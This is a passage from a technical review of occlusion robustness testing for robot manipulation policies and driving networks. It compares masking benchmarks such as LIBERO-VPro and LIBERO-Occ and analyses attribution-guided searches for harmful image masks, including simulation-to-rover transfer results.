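*LIBERO-VPro* is a much larger study and changes the camera images themselves. It tests three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and three WAMs (FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM), all trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Its 96 experimental settings apply to various subsets of 40 LIBERO tasks, with ten attempts per task and setting, for a total of about 196,000 simulated episodes. Only some of the settings hide anything, while others delay a camera, move objects or change their shape.

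There are four mask sizes for the target object and four schedules for hiding and revealing it. The same settings exist for the receptacle, the thing the object goes into or onto, such as a drawer. A third group of masks hides "interaction cues": the gripper, the area where the gripper meets the object, or the area where the object will be placed.

The table gives success rates averaged over all settings of each kind.

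| Policy | Nothing hidden | Target | Receptacle | Interaction cues | Brief blackouts or noise | One camera missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 91.3% | 54.3% | 16.2% | 76.4% | 29.3% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.9% | 28.2% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 47.5% | 82.8% | 22.7% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 69.4% | 81.3% | 10.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 84.7% | 96.8% | 70.4% | 67.9% | 21.0% |
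| LaWAM | 98.5% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 69.1% | 86.0% | 18.0% |

π0.5 lost less than four points when the target was hidden and almost 50 when interaction cues were hidden. All six policies lost more from the interaction masks than from the target masks, and the gripper mask was the most harmful interaction mask for each. *LIBERO-VPro* concludes that the policies can make up for a missing object with learned expectations but need to see what is happening around the gripper.

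That explanation is plausible, but the experiment has no control like the shifted mask in the SeeR-VLA test. A wrist camera sits close to the gripper, so a gripper mask may cover much more of its image than a mask over a small bowl. Some of the 50 points could come from the mask's area, or from how strange the image looked. A same-sized patch that moves with the gripper, but slightly to one side of it, would help separate these effects.

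In the blackout tests, losing the image during the grasp did less harm than losing it while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or preparing to place it. OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive early in the task, while π0 and LaWAM were more sensitive after the grasp. Losing the image during the grasp may matter less because the gripper is already in position and only has to close, whereas a robot carrying a bowl across the table still has a long movement to steer.

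Removing a camera for the whole attempt was far more damaging. π0.5 succeeded 2.2% of the time with only the outside camera and 43.3% with only the wrist camera. Four of the other policies also did better with the wrist camera alone. LaWAM was the exception, succeeding 35.0% of the time with the outside camera alone and 0.9% with the wrist camera alone. These scores probably overstate how much essential information each camera provides, since the policies had trained with two working cameras.

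Old images were about as harmful as missing ones. When one camera's images were delayed, frozen or replayed from earlier in the attempt, average success ranged from 16.6% for LaWAM to 34.5% for LingBot-VA. Old images would not affect an arm that was repeating a memorised movement, so the policies evidently respond to what the cameras show as they work, even if they don't need a clear view of the target. However, an old image withholds current information and also shows the gripper in the wrong place.

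### Success without seeing the object

A policy might complete the task with the target masked because it recognises a partly hidden bowl. It could also rely on the bowl's usual position, the view from the other camera, or non-visual inputs such as joint readings. The success rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore labels object masking "diagnostic" and does not count a high score as proof of robustness. It applies the same label to the interaction masks.

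To interpret the score, a tester needs a second test for which these explanations predict different outcomes. The most informative one in *LIBERO-VPro* moves the target and puts a different object in the target's usual place, without hiding anything. A policy that finds its target by sight should reach for it in the new position, whereas one that relies on a spatial prior should reach toward the old position.

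π0.5 did best of the six policies, but its success rate fell from 97.2% to 22.3%. LaWAM fell to 14.5%, LingBot-VA to 8.0%, FastWAM to 4.8% and OpenVLA-OFT to 4.3%. Distractors elsewhere in the scene did much less harm, so the presence of an extra object was not the main problem. With a distractor that shared the target's category, colour, shape or use, π0.5 still succeeded between 88% and 94% of the time. When the distractor stood in the usual place, the gripper much more often touched only the distractor, which also supports the spatial explanation.

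A policy that completes 93% of its attempts with the target masked may be reaching for a memorized position. In the bowl-and-drawer task, if a mug were in the bowl's usual place and the bowl were beside it, the policy would probably pick up the mug.

The distractor test is not conclusive, because a policy may see the bowl in its new position but fail to grasp it there, having never practised that movement. The contact records make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but moving the target and leaving its old place empty would be a useful control. Another would be to mask the target after moving it. If the policy succeeds under a mask only when the target is in its usual place, the mask result must depend on the prior.

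Two further tests in *LIBERO-VPro* point to learned routines. One changed the scene, for example by closing a container that normally starts open so that the robot had to open it first, and π0.5 succeeded 64.8% of the time. The other left the container as it was but made it hard to see whether it was open, and π0.5 succeeded 97.1% of the time. A policy that carries out its usual sequence without checking would do well in the second test but badly in the first, where that sequence no longer fits the scene.

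A test of LingBot-VA provides a rare measure of how well a robot can perform with almost no vision. This WAM generates images of what it expects to happen next. The testers gave it one real observation at the start, then replaced the camera images with its own predictions. It still completed 53.8% of its attempts, compared with 97.0% normally. It completed 81% in LIBERO-Goal, where the objects keep the same arrangement, but only 22% in the ten long tasks. A score of 80% on LIBERO-Goal under a mask would therefore be weak evidence that this policy was using the visible part of the image.

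### Trials on a physical robot

*LIBERO-VPro* also reports 200 trials on a real Franka arm with an outside camera and a wrist camera. Two policies, π0.5 and LaWAM, attempted a pick-and-place task and a simpler task of moving an object across a tabletop. The results table shows successes out of ten trials.

| Task and policy | Normal | Outside camera black | Target hidden from outside camera | Distractor in usual place | Outside camera delayed |
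|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, π0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick and place, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Move, π0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The distractor result clearly holds on the real robot too, with one success in 40 attempts. Each rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from ten attempts, but the drops from eight or ten successes to none or one are too large to be due to chance.

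None of these trials hid the target from both cameras, so the finding that robots tolerate target masks has not been directly confirmed in physical tests. In the closest condition, which hid the target from the outside camera but not the wrist camera, success fell to 3 out of 10 in one case and to zero in the other three. In simulation, masking the target had seemed almost harmless.

Delaying the outside camera produced the largest difference between tasks. On the move task, π0.5 completed every attempt when the outside images were one planning cycle old, but only one when they were black. A slightly old image still shows where an untouched object is. The black image removed that information and was also unfamiliar, and the trials can't separate the two causes.

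### A study with much larger losses

Shi and colleagues masked objects in the same four sets of LIBERO tasks and reported the results for each of their three fills separately. The table shows the average drop in success rate, in percentage points rounded to whole numbers.

| Hidden region and fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Target, black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
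| Target, mosaic | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Gripper, background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper, black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Gripper, mosaic | 12 | 35 | 0 |
| Everything except task objects and robot, black | 25 | 30 | 27 |

Replacing the target with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76.45 points, from 86.6% to about 10%. Even the mildest fill caused a 29-point drop, compared with four points under the target masks of *LIBERO-VPro*. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT rely on visual information about the target to guide their actions, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion that spatial priors can replace that information.

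The averages hide large differences between tasks. With the target painted out in the background colour, OpenVLA-OFT failed all or nearly all attempts at nine of the ten long tasks. In the tenth, it put a book into a desk caddy in 100% of attempts with any of the three fills, so it evidently did not need to see the book. The average success rate of 10.4% describes none of these tasks well, and a tester who had chosen only the book task would have reported perfect robustness.

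A fourth policy, X-VLA, was far more tolerant. With background fill, it lost about 21 points on average across the four sets of tasks. In LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts one grocery item in a basket, X-VLA succeeded 94.2% of the time with the item painted out, against 98.6% normally. This is hard to explain without a spatial prior, unless the fill left some trace of the item. In Simpler, a different simulated benchmark, the same fill reduced X-VLA's success from 79.2% to 27.1%. Its tolerance was therefore not general, and may have depended on how predictable the objects' positions are in LIBERO.

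Shi and colleagues also blocked the connections inside π0.5 that carry visual information to the action part of the network, so the policy could not use the images at all while generating its actions. Success fell from 96.9% to 1.0%, whereas blocking the words of the instruction in the same way lowered it by only 1.3 points. A spatial prior in this policy probably combines an expectation about the object with a view of the surrounding scene, since it is evidently not a complete movement that the policy can perform without images. The losses of 25 to 30 points from a blackened background fit that explanation, although so much black could also have disrupted the networks for other reasons.

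### What could explain the conflict

The two studies used different masks and reported their results differently.

| | *LIBERO-VPro* | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fill for objects | Not stated | Background colour, black or mosaic |
| Cameras masked | Not stated | Every view that shows the region |
| Share of the object | 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | The whole region |
| Timing | Includes four schedules that hide or reveal the object | No schedule that reveals the object |
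| π0.5 with nothing hidden | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with nothing hidden | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| Reported average | All shares and schedules together | Each fill separately |

Averaging explains some of the gap. If a mask over a quarter of the bowl does no harm, including it in the average makes the effect of a full mask look smaller. But this effect is limited. The percentages in *LIBERO-VPro* fit an average of eight equally weighted settings, which would be the four shares and the four schedules. π0.5 lost 3.8 points on average, so its eight losses add up to about 30 points. No single mask could have caused a larger loss unless some of the others improved performance. A 30-point loss would match the mosaic result of Shi and colleagues but not the losses of 46 and 76 points from the other two fills.

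The checkpoint, meaning the particular trained version of the policy, may also matter. In another experiment in the same paper, Shi and colleagues' π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with nothing hidden, ten points more than in the masking experiment. The masking runs may have used a weaker checkpoint or a different set-up, and a policy that already fails more often could be more easily disturbed. OpenVLA-OFT's results are evidence against this being the main explanation, because its unmasked scores in the two studies differ by less than a point, yet it lost 6 points under one set of target masks and between 18 and 60 under the other.

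The choice of cameras could account for much of the difference. If *LIBERO-VPro* masked the target only in the outside view, π0.5 could still see it through the wrist camera, which it relies on more. Shi and colleagues prevented this, so they would have tested a robot that could not see the object at all, while *LIBERO-VPro* would have tested one with a single blocked camera.

However, another result in *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that the cameras may not be the full explanation. In one group of simulated tests, an object appeared in only one of the two camera views because the testers had altered one view and not the other. π0.5 succeeded 56.8% of the time, a drop of 40 points. If this alteration hid the target from one camera, as in the physical trials, then it reduced success more than even the worst target mask could have. The most likely reason is that the two methods left different traces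 in the image.

The fill could produce this kind of difference. A visible patch over the bowl suggests that something is there, while background paint shows an empty table, as if the bowl were gone. A policy that reaches for whatever is in the usual place would still succeed with the patch, fail when the table looks empty, and pick up a distractor in the bowl's place. This would explain much of the evidence, including the mild effect of target masks and the collapse in the distractor test. It doesn't explain why black paint, which can leave a clear outline, lowered the scores of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT by more than 45 points each.

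The same puzzle appears in a task close to the running example, putting the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and closing it. Black paint on a black bowl should leave much of its appearance unchanged, yet π0.5 fell from 90% to 2% and OpenVLA-OFT from 94% to zero. The shading and edges inside the bowl may have mattered more than its colour, or the mask may have covered more than the bowl. Shi and colleagues took their target masks from the simulator's object outlines or from annotations of task-relevant objects. LIBERO's own list of these objects for the similar top-drawer task includes the cabinet as well as the bowl. If the masks followed such lists, they hid the object and its destination together. *LIBERO-VPro* hid them separately, and a robot might cope with losing either cue but fail without both.

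The gripper results are even harder to reconcile. OpenVLA-OFT lost 81 points when *LIBERO-VPro* hid interaction cues, but no more than 3 when Shi and colleagues hid the gripper with any fill. The small loss makes sense because this policy also receives readings of the robot's own position and can locate the gripper without seeing it. OpenVLA, which has no such readings, lost 52 points with background fill. The 81-point loss is therefore surprising. Some of the interaction masks hide the contact areas instead of the gripper, but the gripper mask was the most harmful. That mask may have been a large block that also hid the object and the table around it. None of the three fills would make the two studies agree on both the target and the gripper for this policy.

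Averaging cannot explain the largest differences, and a weak checkpoint cannot explain OpenVLA-OFT's results. Neither study varied the fill, the choice of cameras or the exact outline of the masks while keeping the policy and everything else the same, so the effects of these choices remain untested.

An experiment to settle the matter would be fairly small. A tester could take one released checkpoint of each shared policy and hide the whole target throughout each attempt. Twelve conditions would cover every combination of the three fills, masks in the outside view alone or in both views, and the target in its usual place or moved. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks per condition would total 4,800 attempts per policy, a small fraction of the 196,000 that *LIBERO-VPro* ran. Adding runs with the same mask over an irrelevant area, as in the SeeR-VLA test, would show how much of each loss came from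 the mask itself.

### Agents that operate screens

Some agents operate a phone or computer by reading screenshots, and hiding private details from them amounts to an occlusion test. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared masks over private information that the task requires, such as the name of the contact the agent must message, with masks over private information that it does not. In live phone tasks, agents did better when the masks spared task-essential details than when they covered all details of high or medium risk, even though the sparing masks covered a wider range of content. The type of content hidden therefore mattered more than the amount. Success still stayed well below the unmasked level. Based on a related experiment, Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the program that located the private details, which missed some and covered other content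 by mistake. Hiding non-essential information may thus reduce success less than these tests suggest. The pattern was different in a separate test on recorded screenshots, which compared an agent's plans with and without masks and masked the task-essential details last. Most of the change in the plans had occurred by the time the masks covered about 60% of the private information, and the plans changed more slowly after that. But this test measured only whether the plans still matched, and an agent that plans to message the right person can still fail if it cannot read the name.

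## Automated search for the most harmful masks

An automated search can find harmful masks without a person choosing which objects to hide, such as the bowl or the gripper. A program proposes a mask, measures how much it harms the agent's performance, keeps it if it is among the most harmful so far, then alters it and tries again. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the tester has a small set of harmful masks, some of which may cover things nobody suspected were important.

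For the bowl-and-drawer task, the program might start with a grey circle over the table. If a circle closer to the cabinet changes the arm's planned movement more, the program keeps that position and next tries a larger circle there. A random test would choose each circle without using the earlier results.

Measuring the harm each mask does is the slow part of the search. The most direct measure is whether the agent fails the full task, but if an attempt takes a minute and each mask needs ten attempts, testing 1,000 masks takes about a week. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, uses full simulator runs despite the time they take. Its search varies the shape of the road together with the type and strength of an image disturbance. By default, it runs up to 7,500 evaluations in a driving simulator and scores each partly by how far the car strays from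 its intended path. Other searches first screen masks with a faster proxy, usually the change in the network's output on recorded images, and run the full task only with the masks that pass.

### DeepXplore's rectangles

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran an early search of this kind on three driving networks that steer from a camera image, all based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. It compared the networks with each other to avoid labelling thousands of altered images by hand. If all three agreed on the original image and one disagreed on the altered version, it counted an error. This method misses any mistake that all three networks make together.

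The program repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x)

Here c is the answer that the networks originally agreed on, and F_k(x)[c] is network k's score for it. The sum covers every network except j, the one that the program is trying to push into disagreement. The last term, f_n, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test had activated, which encourages variety. The two λs set the balance between the terms. (Pei and colleagues write the formula for classifiers.)

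Two rules imitate occlusion. The first lets the program place a single small rectangle anywhere in the image and change only the pixels inside it. Because these changes follow the formula, the rectangle contains whatever pattern best separates the networks, which makes it closer to an adversarial patch than to a plain cover such as a leaf on the camera. The second rule imitates dirt on the lens with several tiny squares whose pixels may only get darker.

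Pei and colleagues say the program can choose the rectangle's position, but they don't give a rule for choosing it. DeepXplore's default settings may not search over positions at all. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) ran it with these settings on handwritten digits, and it altered only a window in the upper left of each image. It produced 44 failures from 2,000 starting images.

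Pei and colleagues report between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per driving network from 2,000 starting images, but all of these came from making the images lighter or darker. Occlusion appears only in a few example pictures, which show that rectangles can make driving networks disagree but not how often. Every test used recorded frames, so the results also don't show whether a car would leave the road.

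### One map from 51 images

Sohail and colleagues took a search from recorded images to simulation and then to a physical rover. The rover drives around a track marked with coloured tape, and its network converts each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed.

A mask tuned to one image may work only because of a quirk in that image, but trying every candidate on all 16,048 images in the dataset would take too long. Sohail and colleagues therefore selected 51 representative images. They used DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, to describe each image as a list of numbers. They added the robot's speed and turning rate to each description because two similar-looking scenes can require different turns. They then compressed the descriptions, sorted them into 51 groups and took one image from each group.

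They then applied Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The score for pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

where F is the network's output, x is the image and b is a baseline image, usually black. As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from the baseline. The part in square brackets is the gradient for pixel i at that stage of the fade.

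A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows why the gradient at the final image is not enough. A network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method gives the input a score of zero. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(b).

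Sohail and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 stages of the fade. On a check against 300 stages, the two maps had a correlation of 0.98. They then added up the maps of all 51 images:

H_ij = Σ |IG(x)_ij|, summed over the images x in D

D is the set of 51 images, and i and j now give a pixel's row and column. Taking absolute values prevents a pixel that pushes the steering left in one image and right in another from cancelling itself out. Finally, they rescaled H and divided it by its total:

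W_ij = H_ij / Σ H_pq, with the sum over all pixels

The search uses W to place its circles.

### The search itself

Each candidate consists of up to ten circles with radii of 3 to 10 pixels, which together cover less than 10% of the image. The search runs for 1,000 rounds and keeps an archive of at most 20 candidates. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It picks a candidate from the archive at random.
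2. It adds, removes, moves or resizes a circle. W makes added and moved circles more likely to land in influential regions, and makes the program more likely to remove or shrink circles elsewhere.
3. It applies the new candidate to all 51 images and calculates the two objectives.
4. It discards the candidate if an archived one beats it on the two objectives together. Otherwise it stores the candidate and deletes any that the new one beats.
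5. If the archive now exceeds 20, it deletes one from wherever the candidates are most alike in their two scores.

The two objectives are

f₁ = (1/|D|) · Σ |ω(x') − ω(x)|

f₂ = the number of pixels that differ between x' and x

where ω is the turning speed that the network outputs, and x' is the altered image. The search tries to make f₁ large and f₂ small. A candidate that changes the steering by 0.3 with 400 pixels beats one that changes it by 0.2 with 500, but not one that changes it by 0.1 with 100. The archive therefore ends up with a range of candidates, from small and mild to large and strong.

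The program added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pixels inside the circles. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, most of the picture inside each circle stays visible. The study therefore tests the effect of disturbing influential regions, and its failure rates don't apply to full occlusion. A black circle in the same place would hide the tape, which might do more harm. The circles also stayed in the same place in every image, like dirt on a lens, so the search could not find a mask that follows a moving object.

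### How much the map helped

Sohail and colleagues ran each version of the search 30 times and then tried every archived candidate twice in a simulator. A candidate succeeded if the rover left the track.

| Search | Images per candidate | Archive | Map | Median share causing failure | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 51 | No | No | 53.85% | 3,752 s |
| Single image | 1 | Yes | No | 50.0% | 2,920 s |
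| Several images | 51 | Yes | No | 57.5% | 4,556 s |
| Several images with map | 51 | Yes | Yes | 70.0% | 5,915 s |

The main comparison is between 70.0% for the guided search and 53.85% for the baseline, but the baseline lacked both the map and an archive to build on during the search. It picked out its best candidates only at the end. A fairer estimate of the map's effect is the 12.5-point rise from 57.5% to 70.0%, instead of the 16-point gap, because the searches with and without the map then both had the archive and used all 51 images. A randomly chosen guided run has a higher share than a randomly chosen run with only the archive about 68% of the time. The archive without the map improved on the baseline by less than four points, which could be chance.

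Even the fairer comparison does not account for mask size. An archive with larger circles would probably cause more failures, and the map affects size because it makes the program less likely to shrink or remove circles in influential regions. Sohail and colleagues also report a combined measure that is higher when failures happen sooner and need fewer altered pixels. It rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with the map, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The map clearly raised the share of harmful candidates, but it is less certain that it improved the combined measure.

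The guided search ran the same number of rounds as the same search without the map but took about 30% longer. The search without the map could have run roughly 300 more rounds in the extra time, and nobody has tested whether those would have narrowed the gap.

### Sixty trials on the physical rover

Running the whole search on a physical rover would be slow and hard to repeat, so Sohail and colleagues tested only 60 of the guided search's 600 candidates on it. Half had caused failures in simulation, some quickly and some slowly. The other half had not, and ranged from few altered pixels to many. The rover attempted the track once with each candidate. Comparing each attempt with that candidate's two simulated runs gave 120 comparisons.

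| | Physical rover left the track | Physical rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Precision, the share of simulated failures that also happened on the physical rover, was 58 / (58 + 3) = 0.95. A mask that causes a failure in simulation will therefore probably cause one on the rover too, so it is worth testing there.

Recall, the share of physical failures that the simulation predicted, was 58 / (58 + 28) = 0.67. The bottom row of the table is more useful to a tester deciding whether a mask is safe. A simulated run without a failure was weak evidence that the robot would cope, since 28 of the 59 such runs (47%) used a mask that made the physical rover leave the track.

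Recall also depends on the mix of candidates tested. The testers chose equal numbers of candidates that did and didn't fail in simulation, but around 70% of all the candidates failed there. If each row of the table kept the same proportions in that larger set, recall would be about 0.82. It would be lower in a set where most masks looked harmless in simulation. The precision of 0.95 and the 47% don't change with this mix, as long as the chosen candidates are typical of their row.

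Differences between the tracks may explain some of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. Matching the tracks might fix this, but a better simulator would not. The mild noise probably caused most of the physical failures, because the rover had to complete two laps without it after every recharge. But one trial per candidate is not enough to distinguish a mask that always causes a failure from one that does so half the time.

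For masks that caused failures in both simulation and the physical trials, the times to failure in the two settings had a correlation of 0.62, so simulation also gave a rough idea of which masks were most severe. Because the physical trials included no masks from the unguided searches, they don't show whether the map's advantage holds outside the simulator.

### Guided and random search on other systems

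Chen and colleagues compared guided and random search on a DAVE-2 network that steers a simulated car by camera. Their program alters the shape of the road instead of the image, so it doesn't test occlusion, but the comparison shows how the value of guidance depends on the search budget. They started with 55 roads that the network could drive and altered each one up to 30 times, stopping early if the car left the road. The random version chose the section to alter at random. The guided version made an attribution map for every camera frame and favoured sections where the map changed most between frames, because erratic maps tend to accompany poor driving.

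The table shows the share of roads on which the car had failed after a given number of alterations. Grad-CAM++ is an attribution method that uses the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer.

| Alterations | Random | Guided by Integrated Gradients | Guided by Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 45% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 64% | 75% |
| 20 | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% | 95% |

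After five alterations, the better guided search had found more than twice as many failures as the random one. After 30, the gap was 11 points, or about six roads. Guidance would therefore look essential in a report based on five alterations but only modestly useful in one based on 30. Both guided columns come from versions that chose at random whether to shift the road left or right. Using the map to choose the direction as well did not clearly help, so the map was mainly useful for deciding where to make a change.

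Feedback from earlier results can help a search much more than it did for the rover. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that locate screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Their program adds soft-edged spots of colour to the image, and both the evolving and the random search had 20,000 evaluations per run. Of the images the evolving search produced, 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% caused detection errors in the three networks, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% for the random search. Both searches could only place spots on or near labelled objects, so even the random one had some guidance.

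Feedback may have helped so much more here than in the rover search because this search had 20 times as many evaluations and its objectives measured almost the same thing as the final test, namely how well the network detected the screws. The rover search optimised the steering change on still images, but its final test was whether the rover left the track, and a large steering change does not always make it do so.

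### Reading the results of a search

The share of failures among masks found by a search doesn't measure how often an agent would fail in use. The rover's 70.0% describes at most 20 masks that survived 1,000 rounds of selection, and doesn't show how often dirt or glare would land in those places. The same applies when a search chooses scenes for a robot arm. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained on earlier failures to choose where to put objects that a VLA had to pick up. With only the choice of scenes changed, the success rate of one policy, GR00T-N1.6, fell from 64.4% with a simpler selection method to 34.7% with this one.

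A large number of found failures may also come from a single weakness. Once a program has found a harmful mask over the gripper, it can produce a hundred more by moving the mask one pixel at a time. Kanwal and colleagues counter this by scoring each candidate scene as

α·p + (1 − α)·d

where p is the predicted chance of failure and d is the distance from the nearest scene already tested, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α starts near zero and rises to at most 0.85, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures. A search over masks could use the same formula, with d measuring the difference in position and size.

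An agent may often fail under a mask because it is poor at the task, not because of the mask. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem while searching for places where an irrelevant object disrupts a robot. It divides the table into a grid and runs the same number of attempts with the object in each cell. It then compares the cells statistically, since a high failure rate in one cell could reflect a high failure rate everywhere. A mask search can do the equivalent by running the unmasked agent and a matched control alongside every mask it reports.

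A misleading attribution map can steer a guided search away from a real weakness. For example, if Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, a black pixel equals its baseline, so x_i − b_i is zero and the pixel's score is zero. The resulting map would give LIBERO's black bowl almost no weight, even if the policy depended on it completely.

Suppose such an object fills 2% of the image but receives only 0.1% of the map's weight. In the rover search, about half of the 1,000 rounds would add or move a circle. Uniform placement would centre about ten of those 500 circles on the object, while guided placement would have a 61% chance of centring none there. If the program ignored the map for half its placements, that chance would fall to about 0.5%, and the other half would still benefit from the map when it was accurate. Using a second baseline colour would also help with this fault.

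Comparisons between agents also need equal budgets and a separate search for each agent. Isaku and colleagues searched for altered images that caused errors in one screw detector, then tested those images on another. The images caused errors 42.9% of the time on the original detector, but only 0.8% of the time on the most robust of the three detectors. A search run on that robust detector found images that caused errors 15.2% of the time. Reusing harmful masks found for one robot policy to test a second would probably make the second look safer than it is.

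## Tests with physical obstructions and evidence from use

The masks described so far, whether random, guided or found by search, all alter the image. Outside a simulator, an agent usually loses sight of something because an object located in the scene blocks its view.

Suppose the outside camera is 1 metre from the LIBERO bowl, the bowl is 10 cm wide, and a mug 8 cm wide stands halfway between them. Because the mug is at half the distance, it blocks a strip 16 cm wide at the bowl's position, which hides the whole bowl. If the camera moves 3 cm to one side, the bowl's edge starts to show, and after 13 cm the whole bowl is in view. A mask drawn from the bowl's object label would cover the bowl from all of these camera positions.

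An obstacle also makes failures harder to interpret. The arm may fail because it never located the bowl, or because it located the bowl but hit the mug, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Obstacles between the camera and the target

Li and colleagues generate the obstructed scenes of LIBERO-Occ automatically. A program reads the task file to find the object to move and its destination, then tries household objects at points along the line from the outside camera to one of them. It leaves out any that the robot could confuse with something the task needs. The severity score, the hidden share of the target, is

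S_occ = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

where A_full and A_visible are the target's pixel counts without and with the obstacle. A bowl that goes from 400 visible pixels to 60 has a severity of 0.85.

Within each set of tasks, the lowest quarter of severity scores counts as light, the middle half as medium and the top quarter as heavy, so the same score can have different labels in different sets. A score of 0.85 is medium in LIBERO-Spatial, where the heavy group starts at 0.89, but heavy in LIBERO-Goal, where it starts at 0.82.

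Each scene must pass three checks. The obstacle must hide a good part of the target without hiding almost all of it, it must not collide with anything, and the original human demonstration must still succeed when the simulator replays it. The benchmark's 2,000 scenes come from 40 tasks with 50 starting arrangements each.

The table gives success rates for policies that receive only the outside camera's image. The last three columns split the obstructed scenes by what the obstacle blocks.

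| Policy | Clear scenes | Obstructed scenes | Object blocked | Receptacle blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both lost almost half of their attempts to the obstacles. OpenVLA-OFT had the best score in clear scenes but only the third best in obstructed ones, so a ranking on ordinary LIBERO is a poor guide here.

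Blocking both the object and the receptacle was by far the most damaging, even though only 12% of those scenes are in the heavy group, against 26% and 30% for the other two kinds. Experiments with painted masks tend to leave out this joint test. Blocking the receptacle alone did the least harm, which Li and colleagues attribute to placing being more forgiving than grasping. By contrast, the painted masks of *LIBERO-VPro* harmed OpenVLA-OFT far more when they covered the receptacle than when they covered the target. The groups in LIBERO-Occ contain different tasks, which may account for part of the difference between columns.

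LIBERO-Occ has no matched control. A physical one would place the same mug at the same distance from the arm, but just far enough aside to leave the bowl in view. Without this control, some of the 49 points π0.5 lost could be due to an unfamiliar object on the table or to collisions with it. The replayed demonstration guards against collisions only along the demonstrator's path, and a policy may take a different one.

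Other evidence suggests that the extra object explains only a small part of the loss. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robustness benchmark built on LIBERO, the policy GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 72.0%, 78.5% and 81.5% of the time at three rising levels of a distractor object. At three rising levels of occlusion, its success rate fell from 57.0% to 41.5% and then to 20.5%. The gap at the highest level is 61 points, although a distractor is only a rough substitute for a matched control.

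### What a second camera is worth

Li and colleagues also tested the policies with a wrist camera added. The camera raised success by 2.2 to 8.3 points in clear scenes, depending on the policy, and by 22.1 to 45.5 points in obstructed scenes. Testing only in clear scenes would therefore understate how much the wrist camera helps when something blocks the other camera.

These results may also help explain why the two studies of painted object masks disagree. If a second view can restore 20 to 45 points, a gap of that size could easily come from masking the target in one view rather than both.

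π0.5 succeeded in 90.0% of clear scenes with the outside camera alone, almost certainly after training with one camera. The 2.2% it managed with that camera in *LIBERO-VPro*, after training with two, therefore mostly reflects the loss of an expected input.

### What a replayed demonstration proves

A successful replay shows that the arm can make the movement with the obstacle in place, but not that the camera images contain enough information to choose that movement. The simulator repeats the recorded commands without using the images, so the replay would succeed even if the camera were fully blocked. If the mug hid all the informative parts of the bowl, two scenes whose bowl positions differed by 5 cm could look nearly identical. Both would pass the check, but no policy limited to that one image could distinguish them.

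Viewpoint Imagination (VIM), a policy built by Li and colleagues, provides better evidence because it succeeds with the same input. It uses the outside camera's image to generate the image that the wrist camera would have recorded, and chooses its actions from both. In obstructed scenes, it succeeded 65.1% of the time with only the outside camera. The best achievable score with that camera is therefore at least 65%, and π0.5 falls at least 24 points short of that best score. It is unknown how much of the remaining 35% any policy could recover.

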